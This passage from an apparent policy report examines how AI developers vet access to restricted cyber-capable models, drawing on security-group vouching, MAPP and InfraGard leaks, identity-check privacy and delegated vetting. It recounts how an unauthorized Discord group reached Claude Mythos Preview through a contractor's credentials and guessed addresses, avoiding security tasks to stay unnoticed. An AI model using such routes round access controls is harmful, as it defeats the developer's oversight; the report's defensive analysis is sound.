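| A credit at least three years old for a serious flaw in widely used software | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| The same older credit, confirmed by the software's maker | 15% | 0.3% | 50 |

On these figures, the older credit is ten times as informative as the recent one. Lacking it means very little, because 80% of honest applicants lack it, as do 99% of hostile ones. A developer should therefore count an old, difficult and confirmed finding strongly in an applicant's favour but not require one. The older credit would be much less informative for a tier that attracts states, because a state can employ the person who found the flaw.

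## References from closed security groups

Someone who has worked through an emergency with an applicant may know whether the applicant can keep a secret, which is hard to learn from a CVE credit or a bounty score. Security professionals have long relied on this kind of knowledge to decide whom to admit to confidential groups, where members share details of attacks and unpatched flaws.

An AI developer can rely on the groups' judgement by accepting membership as evidence. Anthropic does this for one group, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). Full FIRST membership can be the only evidence of its kind that a testing firm needs for Red Team Access.

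### How four groups admit members

FIRST is a worldwide association of teams that respond to break-ins. FIRST had more than 834 member teams in 113 countries in 2025. FIRST (2023) estimates that a team needs about seven months to become a full member:

1. The team finds two full members to sponsor it. The main sponsor should come from outside the team's own parent organisation.
2. The team scores itself on a standard questionnaire and must reach a minimum on 11 points, such as having a clear mandate and a code of conduct.
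3. The main sponsor visits the team, in person or by video, and writes a report. The two sides have to discuss trust, but examining how the team protects confidential information is optional.
4. Both sponsors write letters of support, in which they can raise doubts.
5. FIRST's staff and membership committee check the application, and existing members then have about two weeks to object.
6. The board votes.

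Trusted Introducer is a similar service for European teams. According to TF-CSIRT's *TI Listing*, a team needs the support of two established members during a three-week vote to become "Listed", the lowest of three levels, and any member can object. "Accredited" teams also commit to a set of good practices, and auditors check the "Certified" ones. The Spanish agency INCIBE counted 512 accredited teams and 47 certified ones, so a reviewer should ask which level an applicant holds. A team could use the same two sponsors for Trusted Introducer and FIRST, which would make the memberships closer to one piece of evidence than two.

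OPS-Trust is an invitation-only group of people who fight online crime. Its members built software to manage vouching, now called Trident, which other groups can also use. Trident's *Trust Group Member Activities* explains that a member who nominates or vouches for someone must confirm that they have met the person more than once, trust the person to take action, and will "share membership fate" with them. The newcomer joins after enough members have vouched and an administrator has approved.

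The Linux distributions' list is much smaller. A distribution is a packaged version of an operating system, such as Debian or Ubuntu. Many distributions share the same code and therefore the same flaws, and the list lets their security staff prepare fixes before a flaw becomes public. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* names 20 Linux members, plus four other systems on a wider list. To join, a distribution must have at least a year's public record of fixing flaws promptly. Applications are discussed in public, so anyone can comment. Someone on the list, or an unaffiliated person with years of activity on a related public list, must vouch for the distribution's first representative, who can then vouch for teammates.

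### Who answers for a bad referral

Under Trident's rules, a group that expels a member for betraying its trust may also expel whoever vouched for that member. FIRST's admission steps, Trusted Introducer's listing rules and the Linux list's policy set no penalty for sponsors, so a careless sponsor there mainly risks embarrassment.

The Linux list does hold members responsible for their own leaks. A distribution that leaks information must immediately tell the list and the person who reported the flaw, investigate, and explain how it will prevent another leak.

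Groups remove members in different ways. Trusted Introducer drops a listed team after three years unless the team has become accredited or found new support. Groups that use Trident can block someone after a serious breach of trust, such as an arrest on suspicion of a crime. REN-ISAC (2022), a group for universities and research bodies, can end a membership without notice. It also requires institutions to report immediately if they suspend or dismiss a representative.

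Members can also stay on a list after leaving the job that got them in. Kees Cook joined the Linux list as a member of Ubuntu's security team and stayed on it under his Ubuntu address after moving to the Chrome OS team. Solar Designer (2020), in *linux-distros membership adjustment/vouching*, reports that by January 2020 Cook had moved to other work again and publicly asked for his membership to be adjusted. Cook was open about the change, but a developer that relied on his membership as proof of his current job would have been wrong.

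### What a second sponsor adds

Suppose each member of a group has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of wrongly agreeing to sponsor an impostor, and the members decide independently. An impostor who asks two members then has a 0.25% chance of persuading both, so a two-sponsor rule looks 20 times as safe as a one-sponsor rule.

But an impostor can keep asking. The table assumes that they approach 20 members.

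| Rule | Chance that the impostor gets in |
|---|---|
| One sponsor | 64% |
| Two sponsors | 26% |
| Two sponsors, and each member who refused has a 10% chance of objecting | 4% |

Requiring a second sponsor cuts the risk by more than half, and letting members object cuts it by another factor of six. A group therefore gains a lot from announcing each candidate to the whole membership, as FIRST and Trusted Introducer do. REN-ISAC encourages members to object in confidence, which probably helps, since few people want to accuse a stranger in front of colleagues.

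These numbers hold only if the sponsors judge each candidate independently. For its most trusted level, REN-ISAC requires two vouches, one from another institution. It also tells members not to vouch for a candidate just because someone they trust recommended the person.

### How one false member admits others

In a group that requires only one vouch, a false member can bring in accomplices. If there is one false member at first and each false member admits another every month, there will be 64 after six months. Requiring two vouches prevents this only until the attacker controls two members.

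Expelling the sponsor along with a false member makes such a network easier to remove, because the group can then examine everyone else the sponsor vouched for. Without this shared penalty, the group might expel one impostor and leave the other 63.

The penalty also makes honest members more careful. A member who values membership at $10,000 and a friend's gratitude at $200 should vouch for the friend only if the risk of expulsion is below 2%. The penalty does much less to deter an impostor who needs access for a week and expects to lose it anyway. It could also backfire, because a sponsor who notices a friend misbehaving has a reason to keep quiet. A group could fix this by sparing sponsors who report the problem.

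Trident's manual also encourages members to vouch for everyone they can, and newcomers must vouch for some existing members before their accounts become active. This builds connections quickly, but it probably makes the average vouch less informative.

### The false chief executive in InfraGard

InfraGard is an FBI programme that shares threat information with people who protect power, water, banking and other essential services. In November 2022 a hacker called USDoD applied to join in the name of the chief executive of a large US financial company, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2022). The application gave the executive's real Social Security number, date of birth and mobile number, but the email address was one the hacker controlled.

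The hacker didn't expect the application to work, but it was approved in early December. The executive said the FBI had never been in touch. Members could receive login codes by email instead of by phone, so the hacker never needed the executive's mobile.

Once inside, the hacker found that the portal's software let any member query the membership database. A friend wrote a script to download it, and the hacker offered to sell information on more than 80,000 members for $50,000. About half the records lacked an email address, and most of the fields for Social Security numbers and birth dates were empty. The hacker also used the account to message other members while posing as the chief executive, and that ability might have been more valuable than the data.

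Most of these details come from the hacker. But KrebsOnSecurity confirmed that the hacker could send messages through the portal under the false identity, and the FBI acknowledged a potential false account.

Calling the number on the application would probably have exposed the fraud. The hacker mentioned no sponsor or interview, so the case is better evidence against relying on personal details than against vouching. It also shows how much damage one false acceptance can do when every member can access every other member's data.

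### Leaks from Microsoft's early-warning programme

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft tells security companies about flaws shortly before it releases the patches, so that they can protect their customers sooner. Microsoft has vetted these companies, but some have still leaked information or been suspected of leaking it.

In March 2012, code demonstrating a Windows flaw became public. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof of Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (2012) that the details appeared to match what MAPP members had received. According to SecurityWeek, the code contained markers used by Microsoft's security team. In May, Wee announced in *MAPP Update* (2012) that Microsoft had expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese network security company, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

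Later cases are less clear. In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking flaws in its Exchange email servers before a global hacking campaign, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). In July 2025 hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into more than 400 organisations, including the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons.

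Attackers began exploiting SharePoint as early as 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. That was the day before Microsoft's scheduled patches, when MAPP members would already have had the details. The timing is consistent with a leak, but a researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May, and the attackers could have found it themselves. Microsoft investigated, spoke of "multiple working theories" and did not comment on what it had found.

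That month Microsoft stopped sending demonstration code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, as China does, and said they would get a general description when the patches came out. Microsoft says its current rules give these members general information six hours before the patches. Members without this reporting duty can receive guidance 24 hours ahead, or five days ahead if they have a good record. Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Antiy and Baidu, remained on Microsoft's partner list in 2026.

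Better vetting might not have prevented any of this. In The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), Mei Danowski, who researches China's security industry, said that choosing established Chinese firms was reasonable if they weren't under sanctions. Microsoft eventually limited what these members receive, which works whether a firm leaks deliberately or because the law requires it. An AI developer can do the same by offering such a firm a lower tier of access. The developer can also see how its users prompt the model, whereas Microsoft can't see what a member does with a document after sending it.

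### Small groups and shared work

The good these groups do is difficult to measure because members keep most of their work confidential. Some of FIRST's results are visible, though. It ran more than 40 training sessions in 40 countries in 2025, and it publishes a standard version of the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels for how widely a recipient may share information. REN-ISAC uses those labels, and the Linux list explains its own rules in terms of them.

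The Linux list is probably the best model of the four for handling something dangerous. Competing companies such as Red Hat, Oracle and Microsoft use it to fix flaws together, and several of its rules make cheating harder or less rewarding:

- **Shared jobs.** Members take on named tasks, many with a backup. Red Hat, for example, develops fixes, Ubuntu tests them and Amazon watches for leaks. A member that only collects information would stand out.
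- **Short secrets.** Nobody can keep a flaw on the list secret for more than 14 days, so stolen information loses much of its value quickly.
- **Later publication.** Anyone's messages may become public after the flaw does, which lets outsiders check how members behaved.

Small size helps because members can know each other. Trident reports that at least two people interviewed at a 2015 workshop on responding to attacks thought trust starts to fall noticeably once a group has about 100 members, though this was only their impression. OPS-Trust has many times that number, and InfraGard, with 80,000 members, could hardly depend on members knowing each other.

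A trusted access programme has few of these protections. Approved firms don't work together, so they have little chance to notice one of them behaving oddly, and access can last for years instead of two weeks.

### When membership opens a commercial product

FIRST's sponsors assess whether a team can handle incidents and work well with others, not whether a testing firm gets written permission from its clients or should have a model that writes exploits. A large company's response team might have little to do with its testers. Full membership is therefore good evidence that an organisation is real and that its peers know it, but weak evidence about authorisation.

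MAPP, by contrast, excludes companies that make penetration testing tools or other products for attacking networks. That rule would exclude many honest applicants for Red Team Access, so a developer can't treat membership of one security group as equivalent to membership of another.

Granting AI access on the basis of membership also changes who wants to join. Until recently, a team joined FIRST mainly to exchange information. Now a testing firm might join only to get access to Claude, contribute nothing and ask busy members to sponsor it. A sponsor could face pressure from a client, or an offer of payment. Members could also object to a competitor's application for commercial reasons. There is no public evidence that any of this has happened yet, and a seven-month joining process will put off many firms because Anthropic accepts a recent CVE credit as an alternative.

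A developer can reduce these problems by giving more weight to memberships that began before AI companies started accepting them. It should check that the applicant is a full member, because FIRST has Associate members, which need only one sponsor and about two months to join (FIRST, 2024). It could then ask a sponsor when they last worked with the testing team and whether they would trust the team with exploit code.

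Some groups make it difficult to check even whether someone is a member. REN-ISAC may publish the names of member institutions, but it generally can't confirm a person's membership to an outsider without that person's permission.

Sponsorship also favours people who already have connections. FIRST advises candidates to approach teams in their own region or industry, which is much easier in Spain than in a country with no members. FIRST's staff can help with introductions, though they expect the candidate to suggest whom to approach. REN-ISAC acknowledges that vouching is "ineffective" for reaching institutions whose staff aren't well known in the community. A good testing firm in a country with no members may need months to find two sponsors, so a developer should let it qualify in other ways.

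## Applicants who work under a pseudonym, and the privacy cost of identity checks

A sponsor can vouch for a colleague, but some respected researchers have never told their colleagues who they are. They publish under a pseudonym, often for many years, and the companies that fix the flaws they report know them only by an online handle. A developer can check their work fairly easily, but these researchers don't want to show a passport.

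### Why researchers hide their names

One reason researchers use pseudonyms is the fear of legal action. In a 2016 survey by a working group of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60% of researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a software maker to disclose a flaw. The survey predates the US Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop private lawsuits or bind other countries. In January 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000 after he found that the company Modern Solution was exposing data about online shoppers. He had reached the data with a password stored in readable form in the company's own software.

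Researchers who expose criminals risk retaliation. The journalist Brian Krebs writes KrebsOnSecurity under his own name, and in 2013 a Ukrainian fraudster had heroin sent to his home and planned to tip off the police. Researchers who use a pseudonym can still be identified. In May 2017 a researcher known as MalwareTech stopped WannaCry, malware that had locked computers in British hospitals, and newspapers revealed within days that he was Marcus Hutchins.

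Other researchers have reason to fear a government, sometimes their own. In December 2021 China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. One of the company's engineers had reported a critical flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software, to its developers abroad, and the company hadn't promptly told the ministry. The ministry punished the company, but an engineer could reasonably conclude that reporting flaws under a handle is safer.

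Harassment can affect people on both sides of a disclosure. In February 2026 a researcher known as vmfunc and two others published an analysis of code from Persona, the firm that checks IDs for Anthropic and OpenAI. vmfunc (2026) writes in *the watchers, pt. 2* that whenever a post gets attention, strangers start emailing whoever they think will hurt the researcher most. The analysis also listed Persona employees whose names appeared in the code. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, wrote that people on the list, some of them interns and new graduates, were receiving violent threats. vmfunc took the names down.

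### What the programmes offer them

Anthropic and OpenAI limit individuals to the lowest tier whatever name they use, so the main obstacle to the higher tiers is applying as an individual rather than using a pseudonym. At the lowest tier, the problem for pseudonymous applicants is that both companies require government ID.

Anthropic also asks individuals applying for Defense Access to describe their security work, but it doesn't ask for a public track record. A pseudonymous researcher could therefore apply under their legal name without mentioning the handle. They would lose their best evidence, the work credited to that handle, because Anthropic wants the name on any evidence to match the person it is verifying.

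A researcher who doesn't disclose their handle may still be linked to it before long. If they use Claude to analyse a flaw in March and announce the same flaw under the handle in June, anyone with the session records and the ID can connect the handle to their legal name. Both programmes also require a paid plan, and most people pay with a card in their own name.

A pseudonymous researcher could in principle qualify for the higher tiers by registering a company. But whoever applies on its behalf still has to show ID, and many company registries publish directors' names.

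### Who can obtain the identity records

The check can collect an image of the document and the details on it, such as the ID number and date of birth, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* explains that Persona also turns the selfie into a template of the face's geometry. If this data is stolen, people can't change their face or date of birth as they would a password.

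Persona may use Anthropic applicants' images only for verification and fraud prevention. Anthropic sets the retention period, but its help page doesn't include it. The company says it doesn't train models on identity data. Song told vmfunc that Persona lets customers keep records for up to three years, and that OpenAI's limit is one year.

The February analysis showed less about Persona than the uproar suggested. The researchers found nearly 2,500 readable source files on a test server. The files showed that Persona offers 269 kinds of check, including searches for bad press about a person. In *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, writes that the company shut the server down 24 minutes after its security team heard about the post. He says that the server held no customer data and that browsers already download the same code in a less readable form.

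Song says customers choose which checks to run. He says OpenAI's watchlist service compares only a name, birth date and country with public sanctions and warning lists, stores nothing and uses no face matching. vmfunc confirmed from public certificate records that the service has existed since November 2023, but could not confirm what it does with the data.

Song also wrote that more than 99% of matches against watchlists and lists of political figures are false, and that 20 entries cause over 40% of the false matches. An honest researcher who shares a name with someone on a list could have trouble getting approved and never learn why, because OpenAI doesn't let its support staff overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

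An identity check lets the AI developer link a person to everything they ask the model. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* lists easier activity tracking among the benefits to Anthropic, but this tracking is a drawback for a researcher with unpublished findings.

Courts and governments can also demand the records. Anthropic says it shares identity data when valid legal process requires it. A software maker that wanted to sue an unnamed researcher, and suspected the researcher had an account, could ask a court to make Anthropic identify them. vmfunc asked Persona whether police could obtain data on people who fail its screening, and under what process, but Song didn't answer the question in his published emails.

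Stored IDs can be stolen as well as obtained by court order. In 2025 hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of Discord, a chat service that had asked them to prove their age. Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, reports that Discord traced the breach to 5CA, an outside company, and said it affected only people who had contacted its support or safety teams. Persona wasn't involved, as Discord tried it only after the leak, for less than a month in 2026. The case suggests that customer support can be a weak point even if the identity check is secure. Anthropic reduces this risk by reviewing appeals inside Persona's system instead of copying the images.

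A far larger breach, at another identity-checking company, IDScan.net, came to light in September 2026. Thieves took scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licences. Krebs on Security's *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (2026) reports that a criminal service called Nexus sold scans of identity documents, including the US defence secretary's licence, and gave away Krebs's own licence as a free sample. *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the thieves stole the data from IDScan.net's cloud platform. In November six members of Congress wrote to Persona, IDScan.net and three other companies to ask how they secure, keep and share such data. Persona was not part of this breach and received the letter because it is in the same business.

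### The dispute over Daybreak Blue sessions

A researcher's sessions can be more sensitive than their passport. In late October 2026, OpenAI told individual members of Daybreak Blue by email that it would start using their sessions to improve its models, including its safeguards against cyber misuse. The change was due on 29 November and applied even to members who had opted out of training on their conversations. OpenAI exempted business and enterprise customers, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (2026).

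The strict login setting that OpenAI requires for Daybreak had automatically switched training off, so members had reason to think their sessions were excluded from training. Those sessions can contain unpatched flaws, which are sometimes in clients' systems and covered by confidentiality agreements. Some researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their work to train models that compete with them.

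OpenAI then sent a second email promising a way to opt out. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at the company, told Johnson that members could keep opting out of training and that the purpose had been to prevent abuse, not to learn from defenders' work. In the first email, OpenAI had given the broader purpose of improving models, with safeguards as one example. According to KIberblick, OpenAI can still use sessions that a safety check flags, even if the member opts out.

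Independent researchers have the most reason to protect their identity, but they are the least likely to have a business account, so their work had the weakest default protection. An opt-out helps only those who find and use it.

### Four ways to verify someone without learning their name

The IDScan.net breach strengthens the case for digital credentials that reveal less about their holders, as McConvey argues in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web in breach* (2026). There are at least four ways to limit what a credential reveals.

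The simplest is a verifier that keeps the name and passes on only a yes:

1. The researcher shows a passport to the verifier, which checks it and searches the sanctions lists.
2. The verifier creates a random number for that person and sends it to the AI developer with a yes or no.
3. The developer attaches the number to the account and never sees the passport.
4. A contract lists the circumstances in which the verifier will reveal the name, such as a court order or strong evidence of an attack.

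The last step makes this a form of identity escrow. Kilian and Petrank introduced the term in *Identity Escrow* (1998) for a stronger version, in which the service gets a cryptographic guarantee that a third party can identify the user if necessary. Bug bounty platforms offer a looser version. HackerOne collects tax details before paying researchers, while the company receiving a report may see only a username.

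Selective disclosure lets people show part of an official document:

1. The issuer, such as a licensing office, scrambles each detail separately with a one-way function and a random number, then signs the whole set of scrambled values.
2. The holder gives the checker one detail, such as "over 18", and its random number.
3. The checker scrambles that detail in the same way, confirms that the result is in the signed set and checks the signature.

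The other details stay hidden, but the credential's signature is the same each time, so two services can compare records and recognise the same holder. Issuing a batch of single-use credentials prevents this but makes it harder to recognise someone who has been banned.

Anonymous credentials avoid that trade-off with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else:

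1. The issuer checks the person and signs a credential that includes a secret number k, which only the holder knows.
2. The holder proves to the developer that they have a valid signature on a credential that meets the requirements, without showing the signature or the name.
3. The holder also calculates a pseudonym for that developer, P = H(developer)^k, and proves that k is the number in the credential. H is a public function that turns the developer's name into an element of a suitable mathematical group.

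The same person always gets the same P at Anthropic, so Anthropic can ban that P. The person gets a different P at OpenAI, and without k the two companies can't feasibly tell that the two P values belong to the same person. Someone with two credentials could still return after a ban.

Personhood credentials are meant to close that gap. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024), including researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft, set out two requirements in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to trace or link the holder's activity across services, even if the issuer and the services work together. The holder uses a zero-knowledge proof and a separate pseudonym at each service, as above. With several issuers, one person may be able to get a credential from each, so a banned user might get a few more chances but not thousands.

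| Method | Who can link the account to the person | How a banned user stays out | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier keeps the name | The verifier, and anyone who can compel or hack it | The verifier gives each person only one number per developer | Bug bounty platforms have a looser version |
| Selective disclosure | The issuer and developer together, if they keep and compare records | Only if the credential reveals something fixed, such as its signature | Mobile driving licences; EU countries must offer digital wallets by the end of the year |
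| Anonymous credential | Nobody, unless the design includes escrow | The developer blocks P | A few products, such as proof of age in Google Wallet |
| Personhood credential | Nobody | The developer blocks P, and the issuer won't supply a second credential | World, which scans people's irises, comes closest |

The third column assumes that people don't lend or sell their credentials. The second covers only the credential itself, so a payment card or a recognisable finding could still identify the researcher. A personhood credential also doesn't show whether its holder works in security or is under sanctions.

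Neither AI company offers individual applicants any of the four methods. Anthropic does not accept mobile driving licences, which rules out the most widely available kind of selective disclosure. The first method would be the easiest to adopt, because Persona already holds the images. Anthropic would mainly have to give up access to them and accept a reference number in place of a name.

### Does accountability need a legal name?

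The case for requiring a name is that someone has to answer for serious harm. A handle alone isn't enough for a victim to sue, for police to make an arrest or for a developer to check a sanctions list. A name also helps the developer recognise a banned user who returns.

Defenders of pseudonyms reply that a handle with a long history is valuable, so the threat of losing it discourages misuse. Such a handle may bring its owner bounties, invitations and private reports from other researchers. For someone outside the jurisdiction of the developer's courts, losing it could be a bigger threat than a lawsuit.

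Fear of losing a pseudonym's reputation deters misuse only if other people would learn about the misuse. If a developer closes the account quietly, the researcher loses access to one model but keeps their reputation. The developer would have to tell bounty platforms or announce the ban, and a mistaken announcement could ruin a researcher who can't defend themselves without revealing their name.

Hutchins's case supports arguments both for and against identity checks. Three months after he stopped WannaCry, the FBI arrested him over banking malware he had written years earlier, and he pleaded guilty in 2019. People admired him under his pseudonym, but he had committed serious crimes. However, a criminal record check under his legal name in June 2017 would probably have come back clean, because nobody had charged him yet.

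### A ten-year record and no public name

Suppose a researcher called Wren has reported serious flaws since 2016. Several software makers confirm the findings, but none knows who Wren is.

A developer would first need to check that the applicant controls the handle. Wren could sign a new message with a cryptographic key that the handle has used for years, then discuss an old finding on a voice call in case somebody has bought or stolen the key. The developer would then have strong evidence that Wren is skilled and habitually reports flaws to people who can fix them. It still wouldn't know whether Wren is one person, lives in a country under sanctions or sells other flaws privately.

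Suppose also that Wren earns $60,000 a year from bounties and would need two years to rebuild that income under a new name, so exposure would cost $120,000. If misuse has a 25% chance of becoming public, the expected loss is $30,000, which is enough to deter Wren from selling access for $10,000 but not from accepting $500,000 from an intelligence agency. (All these figures are invented.) Requiring Wren's legal name would add the risk of prison, which matters a great deal in London but much less in a country that won't extradite. The requirement would do little to deter an agency that had run the handle from the start. The operators of Jia Tan kept up a false identity for more than two years, and doing so for ten would be harder but not impossible.

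Under the current rules, Wren can show a passport and apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue on the same terms as a stranger with no record. If Wren refuses, the ten years of findings are ignored. This is a poor use of the evidence, because a passport shows almost nothing about how its owner handles a newly discovered flaw.

Under identity escrow, the verifier would check Wren's passport and the sanctions lists, the developer would check the handle's record, and a court could still obtain the name after an attack. For malware analysis and incident response, that is better evidence than a passport alone. It would also be a reasonable basis for considering Wren for exploit development if the companies ever let individuals apply, but the verifier would then hold a very valuable list of names.

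If Wren won't trust a verifier either, a developer could consider offering the lowest tier based on Wren's record alone. Wren would have trouble returning after a ban, since few people have a second handle with ten years of confirmed findings. But nobody would have checked Wren against a sanctions list, and for an American company that is probably reason enough to refuse.

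## Letting organisations choose their own users

Developers vet independent researchers individually, but they usually approve an organisation as a whole and let its administrator choose the users. This is called delegated vetting. After Anthropic approves a firm, for example, the firm's administrator can add people up to the tier's limit without a new application.

### What an employer knows

Suppose 500 organisations have 75 users each, and 15% of those users leave or change jobs every year (invented figures). The developer would have to vet 37,500 people at the start and about 108 replacements every week. An automated identity check could handle those numbers. Deciding whether each newcomer should have access is harder, because the developer would have to ask the employer who is on the testing team, who has just resigned and who is under investigation. The developer therefore has to delegate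 some of the vetting, though it could still check identities itself.

American employers normally record whether a new employee is a US citizen. Anthropic needed this information about its users in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that, to comply, the company had to switch off both models for all customers. According to GovConWire, it couldn't reliably verify users' nationality in real time.

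The US government first restored access for around 100 US organisations, then lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI customers to consider whether they need their own controls on users' nationality.

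An employer's interests differ from the developer's, though. A manager with a deadline wants the whole team to have access immediately, and if someone misuses it, most of the harm falls on people outside the organisation.

### Software limits and promises

The table separates terms that software enforces from terms that rely on the customer to comply. It draws on Anthropic's help pages, including *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, and on the participant addendum OpenAI was using in August 2026. A workspace is a section of a customer's account with its own members.

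| Term | Developer | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|
| At most 75 users (Red Team) or 25 (Specialized) | Anthropic | Software: if the customer goes over, every workspace loses access until it is back within the limit |
| Access only in workspaces the administrator has chosen, never the default one | Anthropic | Software |
| No API keys at the two higher tiers | Anthropic | Software |
| Only members of the team named in the application | Anthropic | Promise |
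| Background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on which outside servers those devices can reach | Anthropic | Promise |
| No work for clients without separate approval | Anthropic | Promise, though stored sessions could reveal a breach |
| Only the customer's own personnel, and only those who need it | OpenAI | Promise |
| No sharing or selling access to outsiders without written consent | OpenAI | Promise |
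| Immediate notice of suspected misuse | OpenAI | Promise |

The seat limit is less firm than it looks because it counts accounts, so two people who share a login use one seat. Every administrator also takes a seat, even one who never tests anything, which gives an organisation a reason to have few administrators.

Under the "named team" rule, an in-house or government red team gives Anthropic the team's name, its leader and an approximate headcount, but not a list of members. Anthropic therefore couldn't tell from the application if the administrator added someone from the sales department.

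Anthropic's separate approval for client work covers one service or product at a time. A firm can seek approval for a managed service, in which its own staff do the work, or for a defensive product built on Claude, though only with Defense Access. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. A firm that serves clients without approval can lose its place in the programme.

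OpenAI took a simpler approach in its June 2026 guidance, which banned resale and any access for customers or other outsiders. It told organisations to keep a separate workspace for internal security work. Staff could still test systems the organisation didn't own if they had explicit permission, so a testing firm could presumably use the model on a client's network but not give the client a login. Under the addendum's extra terms for government work, contractors may use the model only for the approved government task, not for their own corporate security.

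### The Mythos Preview case

Unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

Anthropic confirmed very little of this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence that its own systems were affected or that the activity went beyond the vendor.

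The rest comes from Bloomberg, which relied on an unnamed person, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The users belonged to a private Discord channel where people look for information about unreleased AI models. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group also used details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training start-up, to locate the model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group apparently guessed the web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models.

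Bloomberg's source said the group had used Mythos regularly since then but not for security tasks, reportedly to avoid being noticed. The source also claimed that the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models.

The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access. It is less certain how they got it, because most of that explanation depends on one person.

The outcome is unclear too. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). Soon afterwards, VKTR reported that Anthropic hadn't confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut them off or whether they had used the model's offensive capabilities. The vendor's identity was also unclear, according to Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. Anthropic doesn't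 appear to have published its findings since.

The contractor was a supplier to Anthropic, not an approved customer, so this isn't a case of a customer choosing its users badly. But Anthropic relied on the vendor to control its staff's access, much as it now relies on customers. An ordinary Claude Console customer shouldn't be able to get access today just by guessing an address, because access works only through a workspace with the right approval. An approved user could still lend somebody a login.

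David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access to Mythos, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Arithmetic supports him. If each person independently has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an outsider in (an invented figure), the yearly chance of at least one leak is about 86% for 2,000 people, 7% for 75 and 2.5% for 25. Seat limits therefore reduce each organisation's risk, but 100 organisations with 75 users each would still almost certainly have at least one leak a year between them. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, which is only a guess.

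### Symantec's partners

Web security has a longer history of delegated checking, including one large failure. A website certificate is a digital file that helps a browser confirm it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities check applicants and issue the certificates, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. Symantec, one of the largest authorities, let partner companies do some of the checking.

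In January 2017 it emerged that Symantec had issued several certificates for sites whose owners hadn't asked for them. *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (Böck, 2017) reports that a South Korean partner, CrossCert, had created them through its access to Symantec's system.

Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a record kept by the maker of the Firefox browser, lists four partners with this kind of access. All four were technically able to issue "extended validation" certificates, which require stricter checks on the organisation behind a site. Mozilla classes some that they issued in 2014 and early 2015 as unauthorised. It also found that in some of the faulty cases, CrossCert employees had overridden compliance warnings in Symantec's software. A limit that the partner can override gives little more assurance than the partner's promise to comply. Anthropic's seat limit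 is stronger in this respect, because an administrator who exceeds it loses access instead of getting a warning that can be dismissed.

Symantec had earlier signs of trouble. According to Mozilla, auditors reported for at least two years running that proper audit information was missing for some partners. An audit of another partner, Certsuperior, found poorly trained people issuing certificates, an insecure network and untrusted staff with access to the issuing system. Symantec made Certsuperior fix these problems under a 90-day plan but, Mozilla notes, didn't check the certificates issued in the meantime until it decided to close the whole partner scheme.

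According to Mozilla, when Symantec closed the scheme it promised to recheck more than 10,000 certificates from CrossCert, and any of the other partners' 20,000 or more certificates whose original checks were deficient. Google still decided to remove Chrome's trust in all of Symantec's existing root certificates, the master certificates on which the others depend, so honest websites had to replace certificates that had nothing wrong with them. Symantec sold the business to another authority, DigiCert (Böck, 2017, *Symantec sells certificate business to DigiCert*).

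Google could punish Symantec for its partners' mistakes because Symantec's certificates were useless unless browsers trusted them. Nobody has quite that much power over AI developers, although the US government came close in June 2026. Outsiders can also check public logs for faulty certificates, whereas only the developer and the customer can see who uses a restricted model.

### Facility security officers

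At US defence contractors, the employer and the government share the decision about who gets classified access. A contractor that handles classified information appoints a facility security officer, an employee who manages its security programme. The officer sponsors colleagues whose work requires classified access, and the government decides whether to clear each one, so an officer cannot get a friend cleared alone. The contractor must also tell the government when it learns worrying information about cleared staff or when one of them leaves.

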